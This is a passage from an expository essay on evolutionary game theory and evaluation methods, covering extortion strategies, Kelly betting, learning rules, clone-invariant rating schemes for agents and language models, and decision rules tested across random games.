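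People respond to how payoffs are divided as well as to how much they earn themselves. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous players did, because people held back some cooperation, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioner's even more. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed data from a similar experiment in which the opponents were computer programs, though the participants didn't know it. Cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against a strongly generous program but ended at only 33% against a strongly extortionate one, although participants would have earned the most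 by cooperating with either.

Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner makes sense if the extortioner might relent. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people who knew they faced a computer, and played for long enough, came to cooperate about equally with extortionate and generous programs, and the extortionate programs earned more. So an extortioner's earnings depend on whether its opponents care about an even split and think that refusing to cooperate will achieve one.

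### Payoffs that compound

Reinvesting winnings creates a further difficulty because gains and losses then multiply instead of adding up. For example, a player might stake the same fraction of their wealth each time on an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time. Each bet increases expected wealth by 20% of the stake, so staking everything maximizes expected wealth, even though the first loss would then leave the player with nothing.

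| Stake | Expected wealth after 100 bets, starting from 1 | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The 83 million is an average of near-certain ruin and the enormous fortune that follows 100 straight wins. Over a long run, about 60% of bets win, so staking a fraction f of wealth each time multiplies wealth by about (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4 per bet. Growth is fastest at f = 0.2, at about 2% a bet. Staking 20% follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

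In 1992, Blume and Easley applied this reasoning to financial markets. They showed that a trader who divides their wealth among assets in proportion to each one's chance of paying out will eventually own everything, if the other traders use different rules of the same simple kind. In the example, this trader puts 60% on a win and 40% on a loss. At even money, that multiplies their wealth by 1.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss, as a 20% stake does.

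A trader who knows the odds equally well but wants the highest expected wealth will stake everything and eventually go broke. Selection by wealth can therefore remove traders who made no mistake by their own standards. It can also be a poor test of who forecasts well. LeBaron (2007) simulated a stock market and found that wealth flowed to the best forecasting methods when all investors had logarithmic preferences, for which the Kelly rule is optimal, but to methods far from the best when they had other preferences.

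The case against staking everything also assumes that one draw determines the outcome for the whole type. Suppose the payoff is offspring, and each animal of a bold type has two with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. Animals of a cautious type average 1.2 offspring with probability 0.6 and 0.8 otherwise. If the draws are independent, a large population of the bold type grows by about 20% a generation, against 4% for the cautious type. If the same weather determines the outcome for every animal at once, each animal's odds are unchanged, but the first bad year wipes out the bold type while the cautious type survives.

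### When ways of learning compete

Selection can also act on the way players revise their strategies. McAvoy and colleagues compared two learning rules in repeated games. Under the selfish rule, a player tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. Under the other rule, a player keeps changes that raise the two players' joint payoff when their payoffs are close. As the payoffs move apart, this rule gives more weight to narrowing the gap.

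In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, whereas most pairs did so when at least one learner used the alternative rule. A learner using this rule starts to cooperate occasionally because doing so raises the joint payoff. When a selfish partner takes advantage, the learner makes its cooperation conditional to close the gap between their payoffs, and cooperating then becomes the partner's most profitable reply. Both parts of the rule are necessary. A learner that pursued only the joint payoff was exploited, and one that pursued only equality got equal but low payoffs.

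To see which rule would spread, the study put the average payoffs for each pairing into the replicator dynamics. Selfish learning took over if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, but after about 60, the alternative rule spread even from a very small share of the population.

The alternative rule failed to spread in the hero game, in which both players gain by acting differently from each other but one role earns more. Suppose the roles earn 4 and 2. Two selfish learners often settle into fixed roles, so one always gets 4 and the other 2. With the alternative rule, learners take turns and get 3 each. A selfish learner is equally likely to land in either role, so both rules average 3 and neither spreads at the other's expense under the replicator dynamics. McAvoy and colleagues point out that this holds for any evolutionary model that uses only average payoffs.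 If an even split matters, the evaluation has to include it in the payoffs or in a separate score.

In *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) let β, the strength of payoff-driven learning, evolve. Their players occasionally compare their current action with the alternative and switch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is the payoff they would gain by switching. A player with β = 0 switches half the time, and one with a very high β switches only when it would gain payoff. A higher β means fewer bad decisions, so one might expect β to keep rising.

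It often stopped rising in the snowdrift game, where each player wants to defect while the other cooperates but would rather cooperate than have both defect. In one example, a player with β = 5 earned 0.86 on average against an opponent with β = 15, who earned 0.52. The weaker learner sometimes defects when cooperating would earn it more, and the stronger one responds by cooperating. The weaker learner therefore gains from being slow to adapt, as the slowly evolving hosts did. Unlike the firm fixed at 9, it increases its own payoff as well as its lead. When β could evolve in this game, it settled at about 5.6.

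In some stag hunts, the population split into players who chose almost at random and players who responded sharply to payoffs, and average earnings eventually rose. In most prisoner's dilemmas, β rose without limit. Each increase raised the earnings of the player who had it, but as the whole population got better at learning, players learned to defect and average earnings fell.

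## How can players be ranked when the line-up distorts the scores?

Average payoff, lead over rivals and growth all depend on who else has entered, and sometimes the line-up produces a ranking all by itself. In rock, paper, scissors, let a win score +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let each strategy play each of the others once. Each wins one match and loses one, so all three total 0. Then somebody enters a second copy of rock:

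| | Rock | Second rock | Paper | Scissors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Second rock | 0 | – | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | +1 | – | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | +1 | – | −1 |

Paper now leads and scissors comes last, although nobody plays differently and scissors still beats paper. Axelrod's reweighted tournaments could show that a result was sensitive to effects like this, but could not correct for them.

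A rating method is clone invariant if adding a duplicate of a player or task leaves the other ratings unchanged. This property makes sense when the number of copies only reflects who chose to enter, as with the 60 cooperating programs from Southampton. But if the four entries are a fair sample of the opponents a player will meet, then half of those opponents play rock, and paper deserves its lead because the duplicate is part of the population mix.

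### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system for chess. Each player has a rating r, and the predicted chance that player i beats player j is

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400))

After each match, a player's rating changes by a fixed number of points, often 16 or 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of a win. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number.

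In rock, paper, scissors, each player wins half its matches, so all three have the same rating and Elo gives each a 50% chance in every match, even though the winner is certain. If a second rock player is added, paper wins two of its three matches and scissors wins one. With both rocks rated 0, the ratings settle at about +92 for paper and −92 for scissors. Elo then gives paper a 74% chance of beating scissors, even though paper always loses that match.

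One number per player cannot represent a cycle, and cycles occur among real players. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network, and an older Go program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Adding two numbers per program to describe its place in the cycle gave the right favourite in all three, but this extension of Elo is still not clone invariant.

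Copies of a player can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the line-up, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because the many close matches against B outweigh the one-sided match between A and C.

### Where the payoff table comes from

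The remedies start from a table of results. For Go programs or language models, nobody can work out this table from the rules, so analysts estimate it using empirical game-theoretic analysis. They pick a manageable set of strategies, run each combination many times, and record the average payoffs. They can then analyse the table like any simple game. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, did this with programs that colour a graph together, training one program for each style of play and simulating the pairings. Many authors call the table a meta-game, even when it covers only one underlying game.

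The accuracy of the estimates depends on the sample. A 50% win rate measured over 100 matches has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The tables also grow quickly. Testing every pair of 17 models on 500 prompts takes 68,000 comparisons.

### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which replaces the head count of opponents with weights from an equilibrium. It works as follows:

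1. Imagine two managers who each pick an entrant from the table, at random if they like, where one manager's gain is the other's loss.
2. Find an equilibrium of this contest, which is a mix of entrants that no entrant beats on average.
3. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly, as measured by entropy, −Σ p log p.
4. Rate each entrant by its average payoff against that mix.

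In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium plays each strategy one third of the time, and every strategy averages 0 against it. When a second rock is added, paper and scissors keep a third each and the two rocks share the remaining third. Any split between the rocks is an equilibrium, and the most even one gives them a sixth each. Paper's rating is then 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0, and the other ratings also stay at 0.

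When the table shows agents' scores on tasks, one manager picks agents and the other picks tasks that those agents will do badly on. Copies of a task then split the weight that the task would get on its own, just as copies of an agent do.

The drawback of Nash averaging is that its weights don't reflect how often a player will meet each opponent. Suppose a beginner joins the original three strategies, losing 1 point to rock or paper and 5 to scissors. The equilibrium gives no weight to an entrant that loses to everyone, so rock, paper and scissors still all rate 0. But if 70% of actual opponents are beginners and 10% use each of the other strategies, scissors earns an average of 3.5 points a match, while rock and paper earn 0.7.

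The line-up also decides which tasks count. On 54 Atari video games, a standard test for game-playing programs, Lanctot and colleagues found that Nash averaging ranked eight programs on four games and gave the other 50 no weight. When they added a human player and a program that moves at random, the weight moved to a new set of four games, with only Breakout in common. Neither newcomer was a copy of another player, so clone invariance doesn't rule out this shift.

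Balduzzi and colleagues had applied the same method to a larger set of 20 players and found that the human tied for first place. They concluded that the Atari collection over-represents games that suit current programs. This is plausible, but a method that puts weight on the programs' worst games will tend to favour a human with different weaknesses. They acknowledge that users cannot control the weights in Nash averaging, and that a small change in the table can change the weights abruptly. In one of their examples, a slight change moves the equilibrium from an even split between two players to all the weight on one. When payoffs are estimated, sampling error could cause a similar shift.

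### Weighting by simulated evolution

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, drop the equilibrium and imagine an evolving population. In a game between two players with the same options, all m members of the population start with the same strategy. Occasionally one member switches at random to another strategy. Members then copy each other, with a preference for whichever strategy earns more, until everyone uses the same one again. If the newcomer earns Δ more than a resident when the two meet, its chance of taking over is

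ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. With α = 0.1 and 50 members, a single paper player takes over a population of rock players 18% of the time, because Δ = 1 − (−1) = 2. A rock player takes over a population of paper players about once in 100,000 attempts.

Strategies keep taking over the population from one another, and each strategy's score is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run. These shares form the stationary distribution. In rock, paper, scissors, the population cycles through the three strategies and spends a third of its time on each.

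Adding a second rock changes the shares. A random switch is equally likely to introduce any of the other three entries, and two of them can now displace scissors while only one can displace paper, so the population leaves scissors twice as fast as it leaves paper. At balance, it spends 40% of its time at paper, 20% at scissors and 20% at each rock. Paper comes first again, so α-Rank is not clone invariant.

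α-Rank's advantages are that it handles games with many players in different roles, always gives a single answer, and avoids computing a Nash equilibrium, which can be infeasible in large games that are not zero-sum. Later work has mostly used it with estimated payoff tables. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) applies it to match data, and Koliou and Vouros use it to rank their combinations of colouring styles.

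### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Three tasks are enough to reproduce the cycle:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| Task 2 | Scissors | Paper | Rock |
| Task 3 | Paper | Rock | Scissors |

Rock ranks above scissors on two of three tasks, scissors above paper on two, and paper above rock on two. The overall ranking depends on the voting method. The Borda count gives an agent one point for each agent it outranks on each task and half a point for each tie, so all three agents score 3. Adding a second rock that ties with the first on every task changes the scores to 5 for paper, 4.5 for each rock and 4 for scissors, so voting does not remove the distortion by itself.

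Maximal lotteries, the method Lanctot and colleagues prefer, does remove this distortion. For each pair of agents, it takes the number of tasks that favour the first and subtracts the number that favour the second. It then finds an equilibrium of the resulting table of majority margins. Here the margins are the original +1s and −1s, so paper and scissors each get a third of the weight and the rocks share the remaining third. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents with positive weight and repeat the process with the rest.

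Voting protects only against copied agents, not copied tasks. If someone adds a copy of Task 1, rock beats scissors by three tasks to one and ties with paper, while scissors now beats paper three to one. Rock becomes the only undefeated agent. Lanctot and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because repeating a task is a way to give it more weight.

That is reasonable when the evaluator chooses the tasks, but some leaderboards for language models let anyone submit a prompt. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the danger with 17 models and 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers. They added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. By the time they had added 250, its Elo rank had fallen sharply, whereas it stayed first under their equilibrium method even with 500. (A model judging its own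 answers may favour them, so its first place means little, but the comparison of the two methods doesn't depend on it.)

Voting can also predict results better than Elo, depending on the voting method. Lanctot and colleagues ranked players using about 28,000 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, and checked the rankings against 3,000 other games. The Copeland method, which counts how many rivals a player beats by a majority, predicted the order of finish better than Elo, but the Borda count, another voting method, did worse.

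### Several equilibria, and deviation ratings

Nash averaging depends on a special feature of two-player zero-sum games, which is that all their equilibria have the same value. In other games the rating can depend on which equilibrium the evaluator picks. In the stag hunt where a joint stag is worth 6 to each hunter and a hare 2, the results are:

| Opponents play | Stag earns | Hare earns |
|---|---|---|
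| The equilibrium where everyone hunts stag | 6 | 2 |
| The equilibrium where everyone hunts hare | 0 | 2 |
| The mixed equilibrium, one third stag | 2 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues had to choose among several equilibria because they treated evaluation as a game with three players, two choosing models and one choosing prompts that separate them. They found 128 mixed equilibria. Choosing the most even one lets clones distort the scores again, since ten copies of an entry get ten shares of an even split. They therefore devised a measure of evenness that counts near-identical entries as one.

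Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and no player can gain on average by committing beforehand to one fixed strategy instead. For each strategy, they calculate the average gain from always playing it while the other players follow the mediator:

gain(a′) = Σ σ(a) · [G(a′, others) − G(a)]

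Here σ(a) is the probability of combination a, and G is the player's payoff. The procedure finds the σ that minimizes the largest gain. Strategies whose gains it cannot reduce further receive those gains as their ratings. It then holds those gains fixed and repeats the search for the remaining strategies. Ratings are zero or negative, and higher is better.

A copied strategy has the same gain as the original under any σ, so it adds no constraint. Splitting probability between copies doesn't change any gain either. The ratings are therefore clone invariant for any number of players and any payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games they match Nash averaging apart from a constant, so rock, paper and scissors all rate 0 with or without the second rock.

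In the prisoner's dilemma, the procedure rates defection 0 and cooperation −1, as one would expect, because it measures what a player gains by changing strategy alone. In the stag hunt, the mediator sends both hunters after stag a third of the time and after hare two thirds of the time. Committing to either strategy then loses 4/3 on average, so the two tie, even though the stag equilibrium has three times the payoff of the hare equilibrium. The method doesn't favour the strategy that can earn more here, although Marris and colleagues say it tends to.

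Ties are also common in practice. On LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, four models from 2024 tied for first under deviation ratings, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was especially good at a different task. Marris and colleagues argue that separating such models requires further assumptions about what matters. This is fair, but anyone who has to choose one model will need to make those assumptions by choosing weights for the tasks.

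### Near copies and strategic entry

The guarantee of clone invariance strictly covers only exact copies, but a developer is more likely to enter several slightly different versions of a model. Liu and colleagues found that their rankings changed only gradually when they added near-duplicate prompts. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, study the general problem of how to weight entries given only a measure of the distance between them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same weakness in training. Developers often fit the statistical model behind Elo to people's preferences between answers, and near-duplicate answers can shift the fitted scores. Reweighting the answers can prevent this if preferences change smoothly from one answer to a similar one.

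Near copies also give a developer more chances at a lucky score. Suppose three versions are equally good, with a true score of 1,000, but sampling error gives them 990, 1,005 and 1,020. The developer can advertise the 1,020. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes that each developer rank its own models, and that no model score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. If the developer had ranked the 990 version first, all three would score 990. The leaderboard's operators don't need to detect which models are copies, which would be difficult when developers keep the models' internals private.

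Other recent work gives up the single overall ranking. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate equilibrium for each context, such as mathematics. This preserves cycles and lets different models lead on different kinds of question.

### Payoffs without a shared scale

Besides copies, the scale of each game's scores can also affect an average. Scaling up one game's payoffs has the same effect as increasing its weight, so an average over games without a common unit depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Lanctot and colleagues found that Nash averaging on raw Atari scores would put all its weight on the skiing game, only because that game's scores are large negative numbers.

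The usual repair is to rescale each game so that the worst entrant scores 0 and the best scores 1. But this makes the unit depend on who has entered:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average without D | Average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 40 | – | 0.50 |

B leads A until D joins. D's high score in Game 2 lowers everyone else's rescaled score there, which puts A ahead of B even though neither has played another match.

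Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a group decision, has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because nobody knows how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Kenneth Arrow studied what can be done with rankings alone. He proved that with three or more candidates, no method that combines voters' rankings into an overall ranking can handle every possible set of rankings and meet three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it orders any two candidates using only how voters rank those two, and it doesn't always follow the same voter. The Borda example broke the second condition, because adding the second rock moved paper ahead of scissors even though their order hadn't changed on any task.

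Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to another does not get around Arrow's theorem if the voters' scales are not comparable. Precise payoffs within each game are therefore not enough unless they share a common unit across games. Without one, the evaluator must accept a method that breaks one of Arrow's conditions or returns something other than a ranking, such as the probabilities that maximal lotteries returns. Using win rates as the common unit assumes that an extra percentage point is worth the same in every game.

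Rankings avoid the problem of units but ignore how large the differences between scores are. If A scores 0.51, 0.51 and 0 on three tasks, and B scores 0.50, 0.50 and 1, A wins the vote by two tasks to one. But if the scores are comparable across tasks, B is much better, with an average of 0.67 to A's 0.34. Gemp and colleagues try a compromise. They give each program one of four grades on each Atari game, according to which quarter of the field it falls in, and then compute an equilibrium from the grades. These grades keep a little more information than a vote between two agents, but they still depend on which programs are in the field.

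### Ranking with limited data

Theoretical guarantees usually assume a complete and accurate table of scores. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) asked which methods find a good ranking quickly when every score costs money and contains noise. In each round, a method chooses a task and two agents, sees one noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking. The ranking's error, measured from 0 to 1, increases when agents are wrongly left out of the top three or put in the wrong order. The researchers averaged this error over 10,000 rounds, so methods that learn quickly do better.

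They first simulated eight agents on 50 tasks. Each task's ranking of the agents was a random variation on a true overall ranking. They then added eight near copies of randomly chosen agents, but measured the error only on the original eight. They also used recorded scores from 57 Atari games.

| Method | Eight agents | With eight copies | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.242 |
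| Elo | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet optimization | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.178 | – |

Soft Condorcet optimization adjusts ratings to reduce the number of pairwise disagreements with the data. Ranked pairs is a voting method that, like maximal lotteries, resists clones. A second version of Nash averaging updates its weights after every score. Its error was 0.019 with the copies but 0.241 on Atari.

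Elo did better with copies in the field than either of the two clone-resistant voting methods, which suggests that it can cope with accidental copies when data are scarce. The experiment provides little evidence about deliberate copies, because its copies were random and did not tend to favour one agent, unlike the prompts that Liu and colleagues chose to push a particular model down the ranking. The result also seems to be only weak evidence against clone invariance. The copies raised the error even of simple averaging, which scores each agent without reference to the others, so much of the increase in error probably came from spreading the same number of rounds over twice as many agents.

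The Atari column should be read with similar care. Nobody knows the true ranking of the Atari players, so the researchers used the ranking that disagreed least often with the 57 separate game rankings, which is itself a voting method. Simple averaging did badly partly because it measures something different, since a large margin in one game can outweigh small losses in several others. Nash averaging was also at a disadvantage in the simulations, because it focuses on the hardest tasks, while the true ranking there was a consensus across all of them.

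## Which decision rules do well across many games?

Tit for tat gives no guidance outside the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A decision rule has to cover other games too, often without evidence about what the opponent will do. Three well-known rules handle this lack of evidence differently.

### Three rules for an unknown opponent

Expected utility with a flat belief treats the opponent's actions as equally likely and chooses the action with the highest average payoff. Maximin chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret against a given move by the opponent is the best payoff the player could have earned against that move, minus what the action earns.

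Suppose that action A earns 10 against A and 1 against B, while action B earns 2 against A and 3 against B:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 8 |

Maximin chooses B and the other two rules choose A. A player who wrongly plays A earns 2 points less than the best reply would, and one who wrongly plays B earns 8 less. Two regret minimizers earn 10 each and two maximin players earn 3 each. When the two types meet, the maximin player earns 2 and the regret minimizer 1. This is another stag hunt, in which A is the better choice if more than a fifth of opponents play it.

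### Random games with two actions

One game can't settle which rule is better, because another game may favour the other rule. In *Smart Representations* (2017), Galeazzi and Franke averaged results across 100,000 random symmetric games, in which both players had the same actions and payoffs. (The 2015 version gives the number of games as 50,000 in the text and 5,000 in a table caption.)

Each type of player combines a way of judging outcomes, by payoff or by regret, with a belief about the opponent. The belief is either flat or completely open, meaning that the player rules out no probability. Every player chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value over the probabilities it has not ruled out. With an open belief, this amounts to maximin for a player who judges outcomes by payoff and minimax regret for one who judges them by regret. With a flat belief, both maximize average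 payoff, because measuring each payoff against the best available reply lowers every action's average by the same amount.

| Average payoff to | Against minimax regret | Against maximin | Against flat belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 6.663 | 6.662 | 6.663 |
| Maximin | 6.486 | 6.484 | 6.486 |
| Flat belief | 6.663 | 6.662 | 6.663 |

Maximin earns about 0.18 points less than the other rules against every opponent in the table, so the replicator dynamics eliminate it from any starting mix. (Galeazzi and Franke describe the payoffs as whole numbers from 0 to 10, but the averages fit a range of 1 to 10. An exact calculation for the flat-belief rule gives 6.66 for that range and 6.28 for the other. The ranking is the same for both.)

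The first and last rows are identical because minimax regret and the rule that picks the highest average payoff always choose the same action when there are only two actions. Suppose A earns a against A and b against B, and B earns c against A and d against B. If each action is the best reply to itself, A's largest regret is d − b and B's is a − c. Minimax regret then chooses A when d − b < a − c, which rearranges to a + b > c + d. A has the higher average payoff under the same condition. The condition is also the same if each action is the best reply to the other. If one action dominates, both rules choose it.

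In the 2015 version, the two rules earned slightly different payoffs. Against regret minimizers, for example, the flat-belief rule earned 6.633 and minimax regret 6.629. Galeazzi and Franke concluded from such gaps that each rule could invade a population of the other. But rules that always choose the same actions cannot have different true averages, so the gaps must have come from the simulation, perhaps from how it broke ties. In the later article, Galeazzi and Franke drop the claim and treat the rules as equivalent.

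It is less obvious why maximin falls behind even against other maximin players, since in the game above it earns 3 against them and minimax regret earns 1. Galeazzi and Franke's proof pairs each such game with a twin in which the two actions have swapped payoffs. In the twin, A earns 2 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 10 against A and 1 against B. Both types of player therefore switch actions:

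| | Original game | Twin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret minimizer against regret minimizer | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Regret minimizer against maximin | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Maximin against regret minimizer | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Maximin against maximin | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

If the payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, a game and its twin are equally likely. Over the pair, each player's chosen row is matched once with each of the opponent's columns, whichever of these rules the opponent uses. The player's payoff over the pair therefore averages to the mean of that row, which the flat-belief rule maximizes. So a flat belief is correct in this environment, and a rule that acts on it is almost certain to do well.

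The argument fails against opponents who take the other player's payoff into account. Galeazzi and Franke added competitive players, who value their own payoff minus the opponent's, and altruists, who value the sum of the two. Against competitive players with open beliefs, maximin earned 6.09 and minimax regret 5.83, so caution helps against them. But competitive players earned only 5.50 against each other and 6.32 against regret minimizers. The competitive players died out in the simulated evolution, as did the maximin players and the altruists.

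In the last simulation, a player's values and belief mutated separately, each with a probability of 0.1%. The population settled, from almost any starting mix, at about 40% regret players with flat beliefs, 29% regret players with open beliefs, 29% payoff players with flat beliefs and 2% maximin players. Regret and payoff players with flat beliefs behave identically, yet the regret players became more common. A payoff player whose belief mutates from flat to open becomes a maximin player and earns less, while the same mutation does not reduce a regret player's earnings in these games.

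### More than two actions

The tie between minimax regret and the flat-belief rule breaks down in larger games. Suppose the opponent has five actions. The player's first option earns 9 against four of them and 0 against the fifth, the second earns 5 against all five, and the rest are always worse than both. The flat-belief rule selects the first option, which averages 7.2. Minimax regret selects the second, because its largest regret is 4 and the first option's is 5. Like maximin, minimax regret scores each action on a single case, so it ignores more information as the number of cases grows.

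Galeazzi and Franke repeated the simulation with between two and ten actions:

| Average payoff to | Against minimax regret | Against maximin | Against flat belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 6.567 | 6.570 | 6.564 |
| Maximin | 6.476 | 6.483 | 6.484 |
| Flat belief | 6.908 | 6.918 | 6.929 |

The flat-belief rule now does better than both of the others against every opponent shown. The order was the same in decisions against chance, where flat belief averaged 6.66, minimax regret 6.32 and maximin 6.24.

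Regret can still have an advantage if circumstances sometimes leave players without a definite belief. In one example, both players have flat beliefs in 98% of games and open beliefs in the rest. Players who value regret then earn about 0.002 points a game more than players who value payoffs, and they are the only evolutionarily stable type. This lead is so small that they would need around 15,000 generations to grow from 10% to 90% of the population. It would disappear if working out regrets reduced their points even slightly.

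### Rules that predict the opponent

None of the three basic rules takes the opponent's incentives into account. A player who knows that the opponent uses the flat-belief rule can predict that the opponent will play A in the original game and B in its twin. The best replies earn 10 and 3, an average of 6.5 instead of 5.5. Prediction is riskier when the opponent may be using another rule or when the player can't see all the payoffs.

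Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, tested ten rules under both kinds of uncertainty. They used the idea of ecological rationality, that a rule is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it. Level-1 is another name for the flat-belief rule. Level-2 is the best reply to Level-1, and Level-3 is the best reply to Level-2. Dominance-1 removes the opponent's dominated actions and then treats the remaining ones as equally likely. Social maximum picks the action that could lead to the highest combined payoff. The Nash rule plays its part in an equilibrium without randomization, choosing the one with the highest combined payoff if there are several. The others were maximin, maximax (which picks the action that could lead to the player's own highest payoff), a rule that picks the action that could lead to the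 most equal outcome, and random choice.

The games had from 2 to 20 actions, and between 0% and 80% of the payoffs were hidden from the players. Players guessed the hidden payoffs from the ones they could see. The two players' payoffs were unrelated, positively correlated (aligned interests) or negatively correlated (opposed interests). These conditions made 969 combinations, and the rules played 25,000 random games in each.

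Spiliopoulos and Hertwig measured success in three ways. One was the average payoff against all the rules, with roughly equal weights. Another was the average payoff against whichever rule was worst for the player. The third was a rule's percentile rank averaged over all possible population mixes, where 100 means always first. Payoffs in the games averaged zero, and the table averages over all game sizes and amounts of hidden information:

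| Rule | Average, unrelated interests | Average, aligned | Average, opposed | Worst opponent, opposed | Rank over all mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-1 | 26.1 | 40.8 | 16.4 | −21.6 | 81 |
| Level-1 | 25.7 | 40.6 | 16.0 | −23.5 | 76 |
| Level-2 | 23.3 | 38.5 | 12.4 | −39.1 | 65 |
| Level-3 | 21.6 | 37.3 | 12.1 | −2.1 | 61 |
| Social maximum | 20.4 | 44.8 | 3.4 | −9.8 | 59 |
| Nash | 18.7 | 43.1 | 1.9 | −8.7 | 54 |
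| Maximin | 16.5 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 45 |
| Maximax | 14.2 | 32.2 | 5.4 | −8.6 | 41 |

Dominance-1 and Level-1 did best overall, and they continued to perform well as games grew larger and less information was available. Dominance-1's extra step matters mainly in small games, because few large random games contain a dominated action. Social maximum did best when interests were aligned, but did badly against an unfavourable opponent.

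When interests are opposed, maximin is the only rule in the table with a positive score against its worst opponent. Level-1's worst opponent in these games is probably Level-2, which predicts it exactly, and Level-2 is similarly vulnerable to Level-3. A player who expects a rival with opposed interests to predict their move therefore has a good reason to prefer maximin, even though its average score is mediocre.

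The Nash rule's poor scores are weaker evidence because Spiliopoulos and Hertwig excluded mixed equilibria, which require randomizing. They did this partly because finding all the equilibria of a single 20-action game would take more than eight hours. If a game had no other equilibrium, their Nash rule moved at random. With unrelated interests and no hidden payoffs, this happened in about 12% of two-action games and 35% of 20-action games. They attribute the rule's collapse under opposed interests mainly to such games, so the result is little evidence of how players who can compute a mixed equilibrium would do.

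The equal weights in the main average are also questionable. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list eleven analyses of how people play one-off games in experiments, and Level-1 was the most common rule, or tied for most common, in six of them. In a population of only Level-1 players, no rule can beat Level-2 if all payoffs are visible, because Level-2 is by definition the best reply to Level-1. The case for Level-1 is strongest for someone who doesn't know the population. *Strategic uncertainty and incomplete information* (2019), an interactive companion to their work, lets readers set the mix of rules. Level-1 and Dominance-1 remain competitive across a wide range of mixes, whereas the Nash rule and maximax do well only when most opponents behave as those rules assume.

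### When a player knows only a range of probabilities

A player's evidence may narrow the range of possible probabilities without singling one out. Economists call the resulting belief ambiguous, and it falls between a flat belief and no belief at all. Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, simulated competition between players who use the whole range and players who pick one probability from it and maximize expected utility.

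The world was a grid of 400 cells, each with a random game and a random set of possible beliefs. 200 players moved around the grid and played their neighbours. After every 50 rounds, the lowest-earning 10% died, and new players took their places, with types drawn in proportion to each type's total earnings. The maximin players chose the action with the best worst-case expected payoff over the set of beliefs. Players using the main regret rule calculated how far each action's expected payoff fell short of the best action's under each belief, and chose the action whose largest shortfall was smallest.

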